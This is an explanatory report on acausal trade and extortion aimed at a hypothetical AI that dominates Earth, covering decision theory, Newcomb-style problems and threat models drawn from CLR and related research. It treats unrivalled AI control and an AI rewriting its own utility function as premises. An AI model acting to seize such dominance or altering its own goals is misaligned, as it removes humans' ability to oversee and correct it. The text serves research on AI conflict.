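# Acausal Threats and Trade Facing an AI Without Rivals on Earth

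## What a dominant AI could still be in conflict with

Acausal trade and acausal threats are hypothetical dealings between agents that cannot affect or contact one another. Each agent predicts what the other would do, or treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, and acts on that. Some researchers think that even if one AI system dominated Earth, with no state, company or other AI able to resist it, other parties could still threaten it or trade with it. Agents in parts of the universe it can never reach might predict its choices. Somebody might be running it inside a simulation. The AI, or whatever it sends into space, might also meet an alien civilization one day. Nobody has observed any of these things, so the case for taking them seriously rests on decision theory and physics.

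### One power on Earth

An unrivalled power is usually called a *singleton*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent threats to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine would all qualify. This report considers the narrower case of a single AI with no rival on Earth able to threaten its control. Writers on AI call a future that ends with one dominant power *unipolar*, and one that ends with several *multipolar*.

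Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows many to exist at once, provided they are too far apart for causal contact. It also excludes a world government on Earth if alien civilizations are within reach, so an AI could rule the whole planet without being a singleton. The threats Bostrom has in mind are to the singleton's existence and supremacy, but an AI safe from both could still care about something outside its territory, such as the amount of suffering in a distant galaxy. Whoever controls that galaxy could in principle extort the AI by threatening to increase the suffering there.

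Research on conflict between AI systems usually assumes several powers. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that works on preventing suffering on a cosmic scale. Many of its models come from the study of war between states. Two countries build up arms because neither wants to disarm alone, or they go to war because neither can bind itself to a settlement or because each has reason to misrepresent its strength. These explanations don't apply when there is only one power. Clifton therefore considers a unipolar outcome preferable at first sight, since a single dominant actor makes conflict less likely, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". He adds that the literature on the balance of power between states gives reason to doubt so simple an analysis.

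### Conflict, threats and offers

In this work, *conflict* means an interaction that leaves all the parties worse off than some agreement they could have reached. Clifton gives the example of two countries that both want one territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each, the stronger country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses of 10 in the fighting. The expected value of war is then 50 for the stronger country and 30 for the weaker. If both trust a computer war game that gives the stronger side the same 60 per cent chance, they can let one run of it decide who gets the territory, which raises the expected values to 60 and 40 by avoiding the losses of war.

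Executed threats count as conflict for the same reason. An *extortion threat* is a commitment to harm a target unless it concedes something, where carrying out the harm also leaves the threatener worse off, whether by using up resources or by risking retaliation. If the target refuses and the threatener goes ahead, both lose something that a peaceful arrangement would have saved.

An offer has the same conditional form as a threat, so the two can be hard to tell apart. A workable test is to compare the target's position with what it would have been if the other party had never considered approaching it. If a man asks his neighbour for $50 to mend her fence, he is making an offer, because she can decline and be no worse off. If he asks for $50 not to knock the fence down, he is making a threat, because declining leaves her worse off than if he had never thought of it. Some proposals are both,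 as when he will mend the fence if she pays and wreck it if she doesn't. A second test is whether a reputation for never paying would help the target. Such a reputation would protect the neighbour from the threat, since the man would have no reason to make it, but it would also keep him from offering to mend the fence.

An extorter gains by making the baseline unclear, for instance by insisting that the fence would have come down anyway. The baseline is even harder to establish between parties that have never met, because that requires knowing what a civilization in another part of the universe would have done with its resources if it had never thought about Earth.

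### What connects the parties

A dominant AI and agents in regions it cannot reach are linked only by prediction or correlation, which is what *acausal* means. The idea depends on a large universe. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Johannes Treutlein (2023) considers it probable that the universe is large or infinite and contains vast numbers of civilizations in parts that cannot influence one another. He argues that some of these civilizations are likely to contain agents very similar to humans, whose choices would then be correlated with human choices. By the same reasoning, some would be likely to contain agents very similar to a dominant AI.

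The forum post *“Fully” acausal trade* compares a game against one's own copy in the next room with the same game against a copy in the next universe. Players in adjoining rooms will interact after they have chosen, so ordinary motives such as the hope of a reward or the fear of revenge can influence their choices. The post reserves the phrase "fully" acausal for players in separate universes, who will never interact.

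Unlike an acausal trading partner, a simulator would have causal power over the AI, and could switch it off or give it what it wants. But the AI may be unable to tell whether any simulator exists. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats this case separately from acausal coordination in a list of ways to probe an AI model's reasoning. An experimenter can test for acausal coordination by putting the model in a prisoner's dilemma with itself. To test for the simulation case, which the list calls "anthropic capture", the experimenter tells the model that somebody will later simulate it facing this exact question, and that the simulators will give it a great deal of some quantity U if it produces an answer low in U now. The offer can work only on a model that wants U and thinks it may be the simulated one.

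Contact with aliens requires no unusual decision theory. If the AI's probes meet another expanding civilization, the two can communicate, trade or fight, and the models that Clifton takes from the study of war apply without modification. The open questions are astronomical, namely whether such civilizations exist and whether any are inside the *affectable region*, the part of the universe that something sent from Earth could ever reach.

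Strictly speaking, then, only the dealings with unreachable agents are acausal. They also depend most heavily on what one counts as a rational choice.

### The copy and the predictor

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) opens with a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin. An agent and her copy sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason the same way. The table gives the agent's payoffs.

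| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, defecting pays $1,000 more than cooperating. But an exact copy makes the same choice as the agent, so only the top-left outcome (both cooperate) and the bottom-right outcome (both defect) can occur, and the top-left pays a thousand times as much.

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Her choice has no effect on the copy, and she does better by defecting whatever the copy does, so a CDT agent defects. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news about the world if she performed it. Learning that she had cooperated would tell her that her copy had too, so an EDT agent cooperates. Under *functional decision theory* (FDT),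 which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, she should choose as if fixing the output of her decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. Here it runs in two rooms, so if its output is "cooperate", both players cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum even though neither influences the other.

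Newcomb's problem replaces the copy with a predictor. A clear box holds $1,000, an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. A CDT agent takes both boxes, reasoning that their contents are already fixed and that taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because it expects $990,000 from doing so (99 per cent of a million) and $11,000 from taking both (1 per cent of a million, plus the thousand). An FDT agent also takes only the opaque box, because the predictor's model of the agent runs the same decision procedure. Humans rarely meet exact copies or reliable predictors of themselves. *Characterising Decision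 Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli, 2023) points out that AI systems might meet them often, since other agents can duplicate or inspect their code.

EDT and FDT recommend different choices when the agent can see what the predictor did. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor supplies the million only if she expects the agent to leave the thousand even after seeing the million. Once the agent sees the million, its choice gives no further evidence about what is in the box, so an EDT agent takes everything, as a CDT agent would. An FDT agent still leaves the thousand, because agents with that disposition are the ones who find the million. This is *updatelessness*, following the policy that looked best before certain information came in, even when departing from it now looks better.

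MacDermott and colleagues make the differences exact. Let U be the agent's utility, D her decision, Obs what she has observed, and D̃ the rule that takes her from observations to decisions. Each kind of agent then maximises a different expected value:

- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

The operator "do" means setting a variable from outside, which changes everything causally downstream of it and leaves everything upstream unchanged. Without the operator, the agent conditions on D = d as she would on any other evidence. The FDT formula omits Obs, which makes FDT updateless. A version of CDT that also omitted Obs would leave the thousand too. The copy dilemma further requires a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one, on which the copy's rule is a consequence of the agent's own because both come from the same code.

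An AI that has just received a demand is in much the same position as the agent looking at the million. It can ask what is best now that the demand has arrived, or which policy towards demands would have been best before any came. Philosophers still dispute which decision theory is right, and whether purely acausal dealings start depends on the answer. An AI that follows standard CDT has no reason to do favours for agents it cannot affect, although Treutlein notes that some variants of CDT recommend cooperating with a copy.

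### Where the idea came from

In a June 1983 column for *Scientific American*, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter introduced general readers to the idea that one person's choice might stand in for the choices of distant others. He had written to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as a single move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two Cs earned $3 each, two Ds earned $1 each, and a D against a C earned $5 while the C got nothing. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles the matter, all rational players must choose the same letter, just as two schoolchildren in different counties both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. They then need only decide whether it is better for everyone to choose C or for everyone to choose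 D.

The replies surprised Hofstadter. Of the first seven he reports, five were defections, including one from Robert Axelrod, who is known for his work on cooperation in the repeated game. One of the two cooperators had flipped a coin. The replies suggest that clever people with similar backgrounds can be too unlike one another for one person's choice to settle the others', though they do not refute Hofstadter's argument, which concerns ideal reasoners. Any acausal argument needs a reason to think its parties are more alike than these players were. Hofstadter called the players he had hoped for *superrational*, but he never published a full theory of superrationality, as Demski notes in an Alignment Forum entry.

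Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, later dropped the requirement that the players resemble each other. In *acausal trade*, each party serves the other's goals in its own region because it predicts that the other does the same, and the two may want entirely different things. An agent that wants forests but lives on a desert world might build solar farms for a distant agent that wants them, expecting that agent to plant trees on its own wet world. Each needs only a reasonable guess that the other exists. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Acausal trade*, which traces the LessWrong account to a wiki page of March 2012, calls the idea "speculative". The same reasoning allows for threats, since an agent able to serve someone's goals in its own region can also damage them there.

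CLR brought these ideas into research on AI conflict. In a research agenda, Clifton describes extortion, and the execution of threats by powerful agents, as a potentially disastrous failure of cooperation. In the closing part, on the foundations of rational agency, Clifton asks whether agents can and should take account of "non-causal dependencies between their actions and their outcomes". In 2022, researchers connected with CLR asked when technical work on conflict between AI systems could make a difference, and they counted wars between civilizations among those conflicts.

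## Why the decision theory is contested

An AI that gives up resources on Earth for the sake of an agent it can never reach must assume that its choice is connected to what that agent does. CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about what kind of connection counts, so each needs a different premise before a distant agent gives the AI a reason to act. All three also require that the AI care about the distant region, so an AI that wants only to run factories on Earth has no reason to respond to a threat against another galaxy.

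### What each theory needs before a distant agent matters

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by what it causes. Suppose the AI can give up 5 units of value at home to help a distant agent, which may or may not be helping it in return. Nothing the AI does can causally affect the distant agent's behaviour, so the AI receives the same help whether or not it gives up the 5 units. An AI that follows CDT therefore keeps its resources, however closely the other agent resembles it. Distant threats fail against it for the same reason, since paying is a pure loss if it cannot cause the threatener to hold back.

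A simulator is harder to dismiss. Suppose the AI sees a 1 per cent chance that it is inside a simulation whose owner will give it 1,000 units if it gives up the 5. The expected causal gain from giving them up is then 0.01 × 1,000 − 5, or 5 units. CDT treats uncertainty about whether the simulator exists like any other uncertainty, such as whether it will rain. An AI that applied CDT consistently would therefore ignore purely acausal offers and threats, but it would still have to consider simulators and any aliens that its probes and messages might reach. The acausal and causal cases overlap a little. If a distant agent predicts the AI by running a detailed copy of it, a CDT agent that cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy has a causal reason to care how it answers, because the copy's answer affects whoever is running it.

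EDT needs only a difference in probabilities. Suppose N distant agents face a similar choice, each is more likely to help, by Δ, if the AI helps, and each one's help is worth v to the AI. If helping means giving up value c, an AI that follows EDT helps when N × Δ × v is greater than c. If c and v are both 5 and Δ is a tenth of a percentage point, the AI helps if there are more than 1,000 such agents. Whether an AI's choice is evidence about agents elsewhere, and in which direction, is a separate problem.

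FDT falls between the two. It requires that the distant agent run the AI's decision procedure or contain an accurate model of it. A merely statistical resemblance isn't enough.

### The payoff record and the dominance argument

Philosophers have mostly debated these premises in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's past choice corresponds to the distant agent's. One-boxers point out that people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, treats this as a plain fact of experience. In a passage quoted in the dialogue *Newcomb University*, he writes that as surely as fire will burn, "so too will one-boxing enrich us". Philosophers call this challenge to two-boxers "Why ain'cha rich?"

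The argument works even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability p, an EDT agent expects p × $1,000,000 from taking one box and (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from taking both. The first is larger whenever p exceeds 50.05 per cent. Weak correlations with distant agents could therefore matter to an EDT agent if what it stands to gain is large compared with what it gives up.

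Two-boxers reply that taking both boxes dominates, because the clear box adds $1,000 whether or not the opaque box holds the million. The agent knows that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever it held. It seems perverse to act against the advice one knows a better-informed friend would give.

Yudkowsky and Soares report that the standard explanation of the payoff record, which they trace to the philosopher James Joyce, is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Anyone can invent a problem that rewards a silly rule. For example, a predictor might enrich exactly those people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would adopt that rule as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a predictor rewards people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards them only for what they will do. Anybody who will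 predictably take one box gets the million, whatever their reasoning.

Whether one-boxers or two-boxers do better depends on which people are compared. Averaged over everyone who has met the predictor, one-boxers do far better. But two-boxers did better by $1,000 among people who found the million in the opaque box, and by the same amount among people who found it empty. Choosing between these comparisons means choosing whether to hold the contents of the box fixed, which is what the two sides disagreed about in the first place. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at CLR, argues more generally in online comments that asking which decision theory performs best cannot settle the matter, because the dispute is over what it means to perform better under uncertainty. He argues that "avoid dominated strategies" leaves a great deal open, and that "do what has worked in the past" needs a further assumption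 about why the past is a guide.

The payoff argument may also support conclusions that a defender of EDT rejects. A review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem* describes Preston Greene's "success-first" approach, on which philosophers should look for the decision theories that best bring about what is ultimately valuable. Applied to an agent's dispositions, this approach favours taking one box even when both boxes are transparent, whereas an EDT agent takes both. The payoff argument in this form therefore supports a view closer to FDT, though anyone who finds it absurd to leave a visible $1,000 behind has a reason to distrust it.

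### The smoking lesion

The usual case against EDT uses the smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In this problem, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Smoking itself does not cause cancer, and people without the lesion get the cancer 1 per cent of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

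Suppose that 80 per cent of smokers have the lesion and 20 per cent of abstainers do. The chance of cancer is then 79.4 per cent for a smoker and 20.6 per cent for an abstainer. An EDT agent conditions on her act, so she values smoking at $207,000 and abstaining at $794,000, and she abstains. She gives up $1,000 for evidence that she lacks the lesion, though abstaining has no effect on whether she has it. A CDT agent in her place smokes. Critics of EDT can similarly object that an AI doing favours for agents it cannot reach gives something up for good news about the rest of the universe without changing it.

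EDT's defenders reply with the *tickle defence*, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Ellery Eells. The lesion works by producing a craving (the "tickle"), which the agent can notice before she decides. Suppose 95 per cent of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Once she has noticed the craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion. The $1,000 is then the only relevant difference between smoking and abstaining, so an EDT agent smokes too.

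Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence yields a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by detecting an inclination, an agent who is aware of that inclination has already learned what the prediction probably was, and her act gives her no further evidence. Similarly, an AI that can inspect its own inclinations might infer from them what similar agents elsewhere are inclined to do, and its final choice might then provide little further evidence. A defender of EDT who wants the AI to cooperate with distant agents therefore needs the tickle defence to succeed for lesions and fail for copies. There is a good case that it fails for exact copies, because an exact copy also shares any last-minute change of mind, so the act remains evidence even after the agent knows her inclinations. The case is much weaker for agents that are merely similar. Yudkowsky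 and Soares add that EDT goes wrong in related problems where the tickle defence doesn't help.

### Functional decision theory and its critics

An agent who takes one box and smokes would do best over a life that contained both problems. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that no rational agent could consistently do both, since in each case a process beyond her control determines whether she is $1 million better off, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a thought experiment about binding promises. A CDT agent is offered a device that will force her to take one box, to be switched on before the predictor makes a prediction. She accepts, because the device causes the predictor to fill the box. She is then offered a device that will stop her smoking, to be switched on before the cancer spreads. She refuses, because it would cost her $1,000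 and leave her chance of cancer unchanged. The two problems must therefore differ in some way that matters even by CDT's standards.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the predictor from the lesion because only the predictor uses a model of the agent. An FDT agent therefore treats the prediction as depending on her choice, but treats her chance of cancer as the same whether or not she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between agent and predictor *subjunctive dependence*, which holds when two physical systems compute the same function.

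FDT agents also get a better outcome than CDT or EDT agents in a case called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will take a stranded traveller out of the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her from a cash machine once he is safe. A CDT or EDT agent would have no reason to pay once he reached the machine, so the driver leaves him behind. An FDT agent would pay, so he gets the lift. DiGiovanni responds to such cases by arguing that the traveller's incentives change because his knowledge changes. In the desert he would do well to bind himself to pay. At the cash machine he does better if he keeps his money, and DiGiovanni sees no independent reason why he should then honour a policy that suited his earlier self. Updateless refusal of threats also depends on the disputed claim that an agent should honour such a policy.

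In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says the principle underlying all these cases is that whether a pattern of behaviour is rational depends on how good it is for the agent. FDT's critics include Schwarz and the philosopher William MacAskill, and much of the criticism concerns two notions the theory requires.

The first is a *logical counterfactual*, a claim about what would follow if some mathematical fact were otherwise. An FDT agent who will in fact take one box has to ask what would happen if her decision function returned "two boxes". But a function's output for a given input is as fixed as the sum 6288 + 1048 = 7336. Asking what would happen if it returned something else is like asking what would happen if the sum were 7337. It is unclear whether every calculator would show the new answer, or whether 6288 + 1049 would change as well. If the agent has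 a twin in the next room, one can stipulate that the twin's choice changes too, but nobody can do that for a whole civilization whose workings are unknown. MacDermott and colleagues find the same gap in their formula for FDT, which would need "something like a formal theory of logical causality".

Critics also ask what makes two systems count as running the same algorithm. Two chess programs might choose the same move in every position except one, or two programs might sort the same list, one in ascending order and the other in descending order. Whether each pair computes a single function depends on how one describes the inputs and outputs. An alien AI would have different hardware, goals and history, so on a strict description almost nothing in the universe runs the same procedure as an AI from Earth, while on a loose one ("find the policy that best serves your goals, and follow it") a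 great many things do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a predictor's model of an agent is imperfect, its prediction depends less on the agent's decision but still depends on it. That seems right for predictors that are trying to model the agent, but applying the idea to strangers would require some measure of how alike two procedures are.

DiGiovanni questions an even earlier step, which is to regard oneself as an algorithm rather than as the particular person making the choice. He says a copy of him is not him, and that advocates of FDT need to justify this step. An AI that runs on thousands of machines at once might find it easier than a human does to regard itself as an algorithm.

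### What philosophers think

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked academic philosophers about Newcomb's problem. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,071 people counted, 39.0 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 30.8 per cent gave some other answer. The total exceeds 100 per cent because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 skipped the question or said they did not know the problem well enough.

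Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post on the data, reports that 73 per cent of the 48 decision theorists who answered chose two boxes and 21 per cent chose one. This is strong support for CDT's answer from the people who have thought about it most, though the group is small. The figures do not directly measure support for FDT, because followers of FDT and EDT both choose one box.

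### The evidentialist's wager

A person who thinks CDT is probably right might still do better to act as though EDT were right. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue for this with a version of Newcomb's problem about saving lives. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy expected the agent to take only B, and is empty otherwise.

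Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking B alone. Under EDT, taking B alone saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives in expectation, and taking both saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives. The stakes are therefore 1 life on one theory and 8.8 on the other. Now suppose the agent gives CDT a probability of 99 per cent and EDT only 1 per cent, and weighs each theory's verdict by its probability:

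Overall value of an act = P(EDT) × (its value under EDT) + P(CDT) × (its value under CDT)

Taking both boxes scores much higher than taking one, at 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 against 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088. The stakes under EDT would have to be 11.25 times larger, about 99 lives, for the two options to tie.

Distant agents can make up the difference. Suppose others face the same sort of choice, and each is one percentage point more likely to take one box if the agent does. Each then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT but nothing under CDT, because the agent cannot causally influence them. It takes 1,025 such agents to bring the total to 99. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, since by one estimate Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives, before counting any aliens who reason in similar ways. They conclude that altruistic agents should usually act as EDT recommends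 even if they think CDT is far more likely to be true. The argument applies equally to FDT, which is also sensitive to non-causal links between decision-makers.

If this argument works, purely acausal dealings could influence a dominant AI even if it didn't believe in EDT or FDT. A little doubt about CDT would be enough, as long as the AI cared about lives or resources everywhere, which would multiply the stakes. Those larger stakes wouldn't apply to an AI that valued only its own region.

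The wager first requires that an agent should hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues offer a simple case in favour, in which an agent can take both boxes or box B alone. Box A is empty, and box B contains $1 million only if the predictor expected the agent to take B alone. CDT is indifferent between the two options, because adding an empty box changes nothing, while EDT strongly favours taking B alone. Someone with 90 per cent confidence in CDT loses nothing according to CDT by taking B alone, so it seems clear that she should. However, hedging leads to a regress, because a rule for weighing decision theories is itself a kind of decision theory. The agent should be uncertain about that rule too, and about the rule for weighing such rules. One candidate rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely and ignore the rest, which would rule out the wager. MacAskill and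 colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution.

Their calculation also adds lives-according-to-EDT to lives-according-to-CDT. Such sums are hard to justify in ethics, since a utilitarian and a believer in absolute duties have no common unit. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is easier here because EDT and CDT are both rules for pursuing whatever the agent values and differ only in the probabilities they use, so a life should count the same under each. One might object that this common scale unfairly favours EDT, because EDT's stakes grow with the size of the universe and CDT's don't. They reply with a case in which CDT's stakes are larger. The agent chooses between boxes of money for charity, and an evil twin, whose choice perfectly matches hers, faces the same problem with half the sums and gives his winnings to a cause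 that cancels out hers. CDT's stakes are $10,000 and EDT's are $4,800. This shows that a common scale doesn't favour EDT by definition, but it does little to reassure anyone who thinks EDT will nearly always win in the actual universe.

That worry is sharpest in an infinite universe. If the number of correlated agents grows without limit as one considers larger regions, EDT's stakes eventually outweigh CDT's for any probability of EDT above zero, even one in a trillion. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*: a theory that is almost certainly false determines the choice because so much would be at stake if it were true. By the same reasoning, an even less likely theory would determine the choice if the stakes under it were high enough. MacAskill and colleagues regard the infinite case as difficult for other reasons too. They show that the principle they use to compare infinite worlds conflicts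 with another very plausible one, that a world is better than another if it contains the same people and some are better off and none worse off. The finite version is safer. With a 1 per cent credence in EDT and a few thousand correlated agents, the wager is an ordinary bet at long odds, and the main doubt is whether those agents and correlations exist.

### What an AI would come to believe

Surveys of people are a poor guide to what a dominant AI would think about Newcomb's problem. Researchers have started to study AI models directly, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda on bargaining between AIs cites a 2025 dataset by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues on decision-theory reasoning.

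*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a difficulty in testing what a model does, as opposed to what it claims to believe. The difficulty arises when an agent may have copies or may have forgotten earlier choices. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter puts Beauty to sleep and then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he wakes her on Monday only. If it lands tails, he wakes her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. Philosophers disagree about whether Beauty, on waking, should put the chance of tails at 1/2 or 2/3.

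Each time Beauty wakes, the experimenter now offers her a ticket that costs x dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and she wants to maximise her total winnings. If she follows EDT and assigns tails a probability of 1/2, she reasons that buying now means she would buy on both days if the coin landed tails. Her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive when x is below two-thirds of a dollar. If she follows CDT and assigns tails a probability of 2/3, she counts only the ticket in front of her. Her expected gain is then ⅔(1 − x) − ⅓x, which is positive below the same price. Armstrong finds that these two combinations generally lead to the same decisions, so an observer cannot work out Beauty's decision theory from her choices alone. Anyone testing an AI on problems with copies would also have to find out how it assigns probabilities.

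The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, citing Cooper and colleagues, holds that attitudes to decision theory "aren't self-correcting", so even a sufficiently intelligent AI would not necessarily sort the matter out for itself. CDT could be an example. A CDT agent who takes both boxes isn't surprised to leave with $1,000, because she expected the opaque box to be empty. She also agrees with the one-boxer about every recorded payoff, so more experience of predictors gives her no reason to think she has made a mistake. She can't learn from experience with distant agents at all, because no news of what they did will ever arrive.

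A CDT agent that could rewrite itself would change how it makes decisions, but only in some cases. Suppose such an AI expects a predictor to scan its code tomorrow. Turning itself into a one-boxer tonight would cause the predictor to fill the box, so it makes the change. If the predictor scanned the code yesterday, the same change would only cost it $1,000, so it makes an exception for predictions that are already fixed. It therefore responds only to predictors that its rewriting can influence, which excludes any agent in an unreachable region. However many times it rewrote itself, an AI that began with CDT would still ignore purely acausal offers and threats, and would regard that as correct. An AI that began with EDT would judge any proposed change by what the change was evidence for, so it might respond to acausal offers and threats differently.

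This reasoning assumes an AI that judges everything by a single standard, including proposals to replace that standard. People sometimes change their minds about Newcomb's problem after hearing an argument, and an AI that treated the question as open might too, or it might hedge as the wager recommends. Even then, its final view could depend on which arguments it found persuasive at first. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore asks how much later AIs' incentives in bargaining might depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and of humans, even if nobody deliberately locks those attitudes in. If several AIs were competing, one that kept doing badly in bargains because of its decision theory might fall behind, but a dominant AI has no competitors on Earth to put it under that pressure.

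## How a threat could work between parties that never interact

Suppose an AI controls Earth, follows EDT or FDT, and wants as little suffering as possible anywhere in the universe. Another AI, in a region the Earth AI can never reach, wants statues of its makers on as many planets as possible, including Earth. The distant AI can't ask for the statues or send anyone to build them. But it can create suffering in its own region, and it might adopt a policy of doing so unless the Earth AI builds the statues.

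As in acausal trade, each AI has to rely on a model of the other, and the threat works only if several further conditions hold.

### From prediction to demand

The distant AI first has to model its target. It has never observed Earth, so it has to infer from what it knows about civilizations in general that an AI like this one probably exists. It also has to estimate what that AI values, which it may not be able to tell from how the AI reasons. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, an essay on cooperation between distant agents, assumes that values do not strongly affect how agents reach decisions, so agents that reason alike can want different things. A threatener that guesses wrong might use its resources on something its target doesn't mind.

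The distant AI must also care whether statues stand on a planet it will never see, because everything it could gain from the threat lies in the target's region. If it wanted statues only on its own planets, it would have nothing to demand of the target.

The Earth AI then has to model the distant AI, because a threat it never thinks of cannot change what it does. It may not need a detailed simulation, but it has to give some probability to the existence of agents that would harm what it values. It also has to work out what they want without being told, including that the demand is for statues and what the statues should look like.

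Next, the distant AI has to commit itself, and the Earth AI has to believe that it has. In a 1959 lecture, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), Daniel Ellsberg observed that threats are usually implausible because carrying them out would also hurt the threatener. To overcome this, he said, the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Between people, these techniques usually rely on something the victim can see or hear. The Earth AI can't observe the distant AI, so it can only reason about which kinds of agent would bind themselves. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of how threats work, mentions another common technique, carrying out part of the threat as a demonstration, which fails here because the Earth AI couldn't see it.

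Finally, the Earth AI chooses its own policy in the light of all this. Let d be what the statues would cost it and h the harm it would suffer if the threat went ahead, both measured by its own values. The distant AI can't check whether the statues went up, so it relies on its model of the Earth AI, which is right with probability a. If the Earth AI concedes, the harm still happens with probability 1 − a, because the model may wrongly predict a refusal. If it refuses, the harm happens with probability a. Conceding is therefore worthwhile only if

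(2a − 1) × h > d

With a perfect model, the harm only has to exceed the cost of the statues. At 90 per cent accuracy it has to be more than 1.25 times the cost, and at 55 per cent more than ten times. If the model is no better than a coin toss, no threat is large enough.

The problem is circular, since each AI's best policy depends on the other's. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can simulate each other perfectly and finds no obvious solution. The target might resolve to refuse, and the threatener would foresee this and make no threat. But the threatener might equally resolve to carry out its threat, and the target would foresee that and give in.

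The answer is clearer when only one side can predict the other. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its move in advance. If someone subsidises the simulation, the simulator always uses it and then makes its best reply, so the simulated player in effect moves first. By this reasoning, if only the distant AI can simulate, the Earth AI does best by being an agent that refuses, because the best reply to certain refusal is to make no threat. However, they assume that the simulator never carries out a threat against its own interest, so their model leaves out the commitment that extortion depends on. If only the Earth AI can simulate, the distant AI has the advantage, because it gains by already being committed to its threat.

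### Which goals expose an AI

An AI that cares only about its own region doesn't care what happens in anyone else's, so h is zero and it would only lose by conceding. The same is true of an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. Suppose it wants the number in a certain memory register on Earth to be as high as possible. A distant agent could fill a galaxy with identical registers that all read zero without changing the one the AI cares about. The AI would have reason to worry only if it thought its own register might be inside somebody's simulation. Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, calls such threats "indexical blackmail", in which the threatener makes copies of its target so that the target can't tell whether it is one of them.

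Other agents can matter much more to an AI that cares about suffering or resources everywhere. Treutlein writes such an agent's utility as the sum of what it produces for itself and what every other agent produces for it. If there are very many other agents, its own contribution is negligible. This describes an AI that wants the highest total well-being, but not one that wants the highest average. An AI that wants the highest total could completely control Earth while other agents controlled nearly everything it valued.

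Such an AI might also take very unlikely threats seriously. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. An agent claiming to control an infinitely large universe threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. The AI gives in even if it puts the chance that the threat is credible at 10^−12. It receives this threat as a message, but the same calculation applies to a threat it works out for itself. The paper suggests that the AI might want to change its utility function to become immune.

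Many possible AIs would fall somewhere between these extremes. If an AI gives distant regions a hundredth of the weight it gives its own, a threatener has to do a hundred times as much harm to get the same concession. A threatener that controls a galaxy may be able to do that much harm, but carrying out the threat would take far more resources.

### When a threat pays

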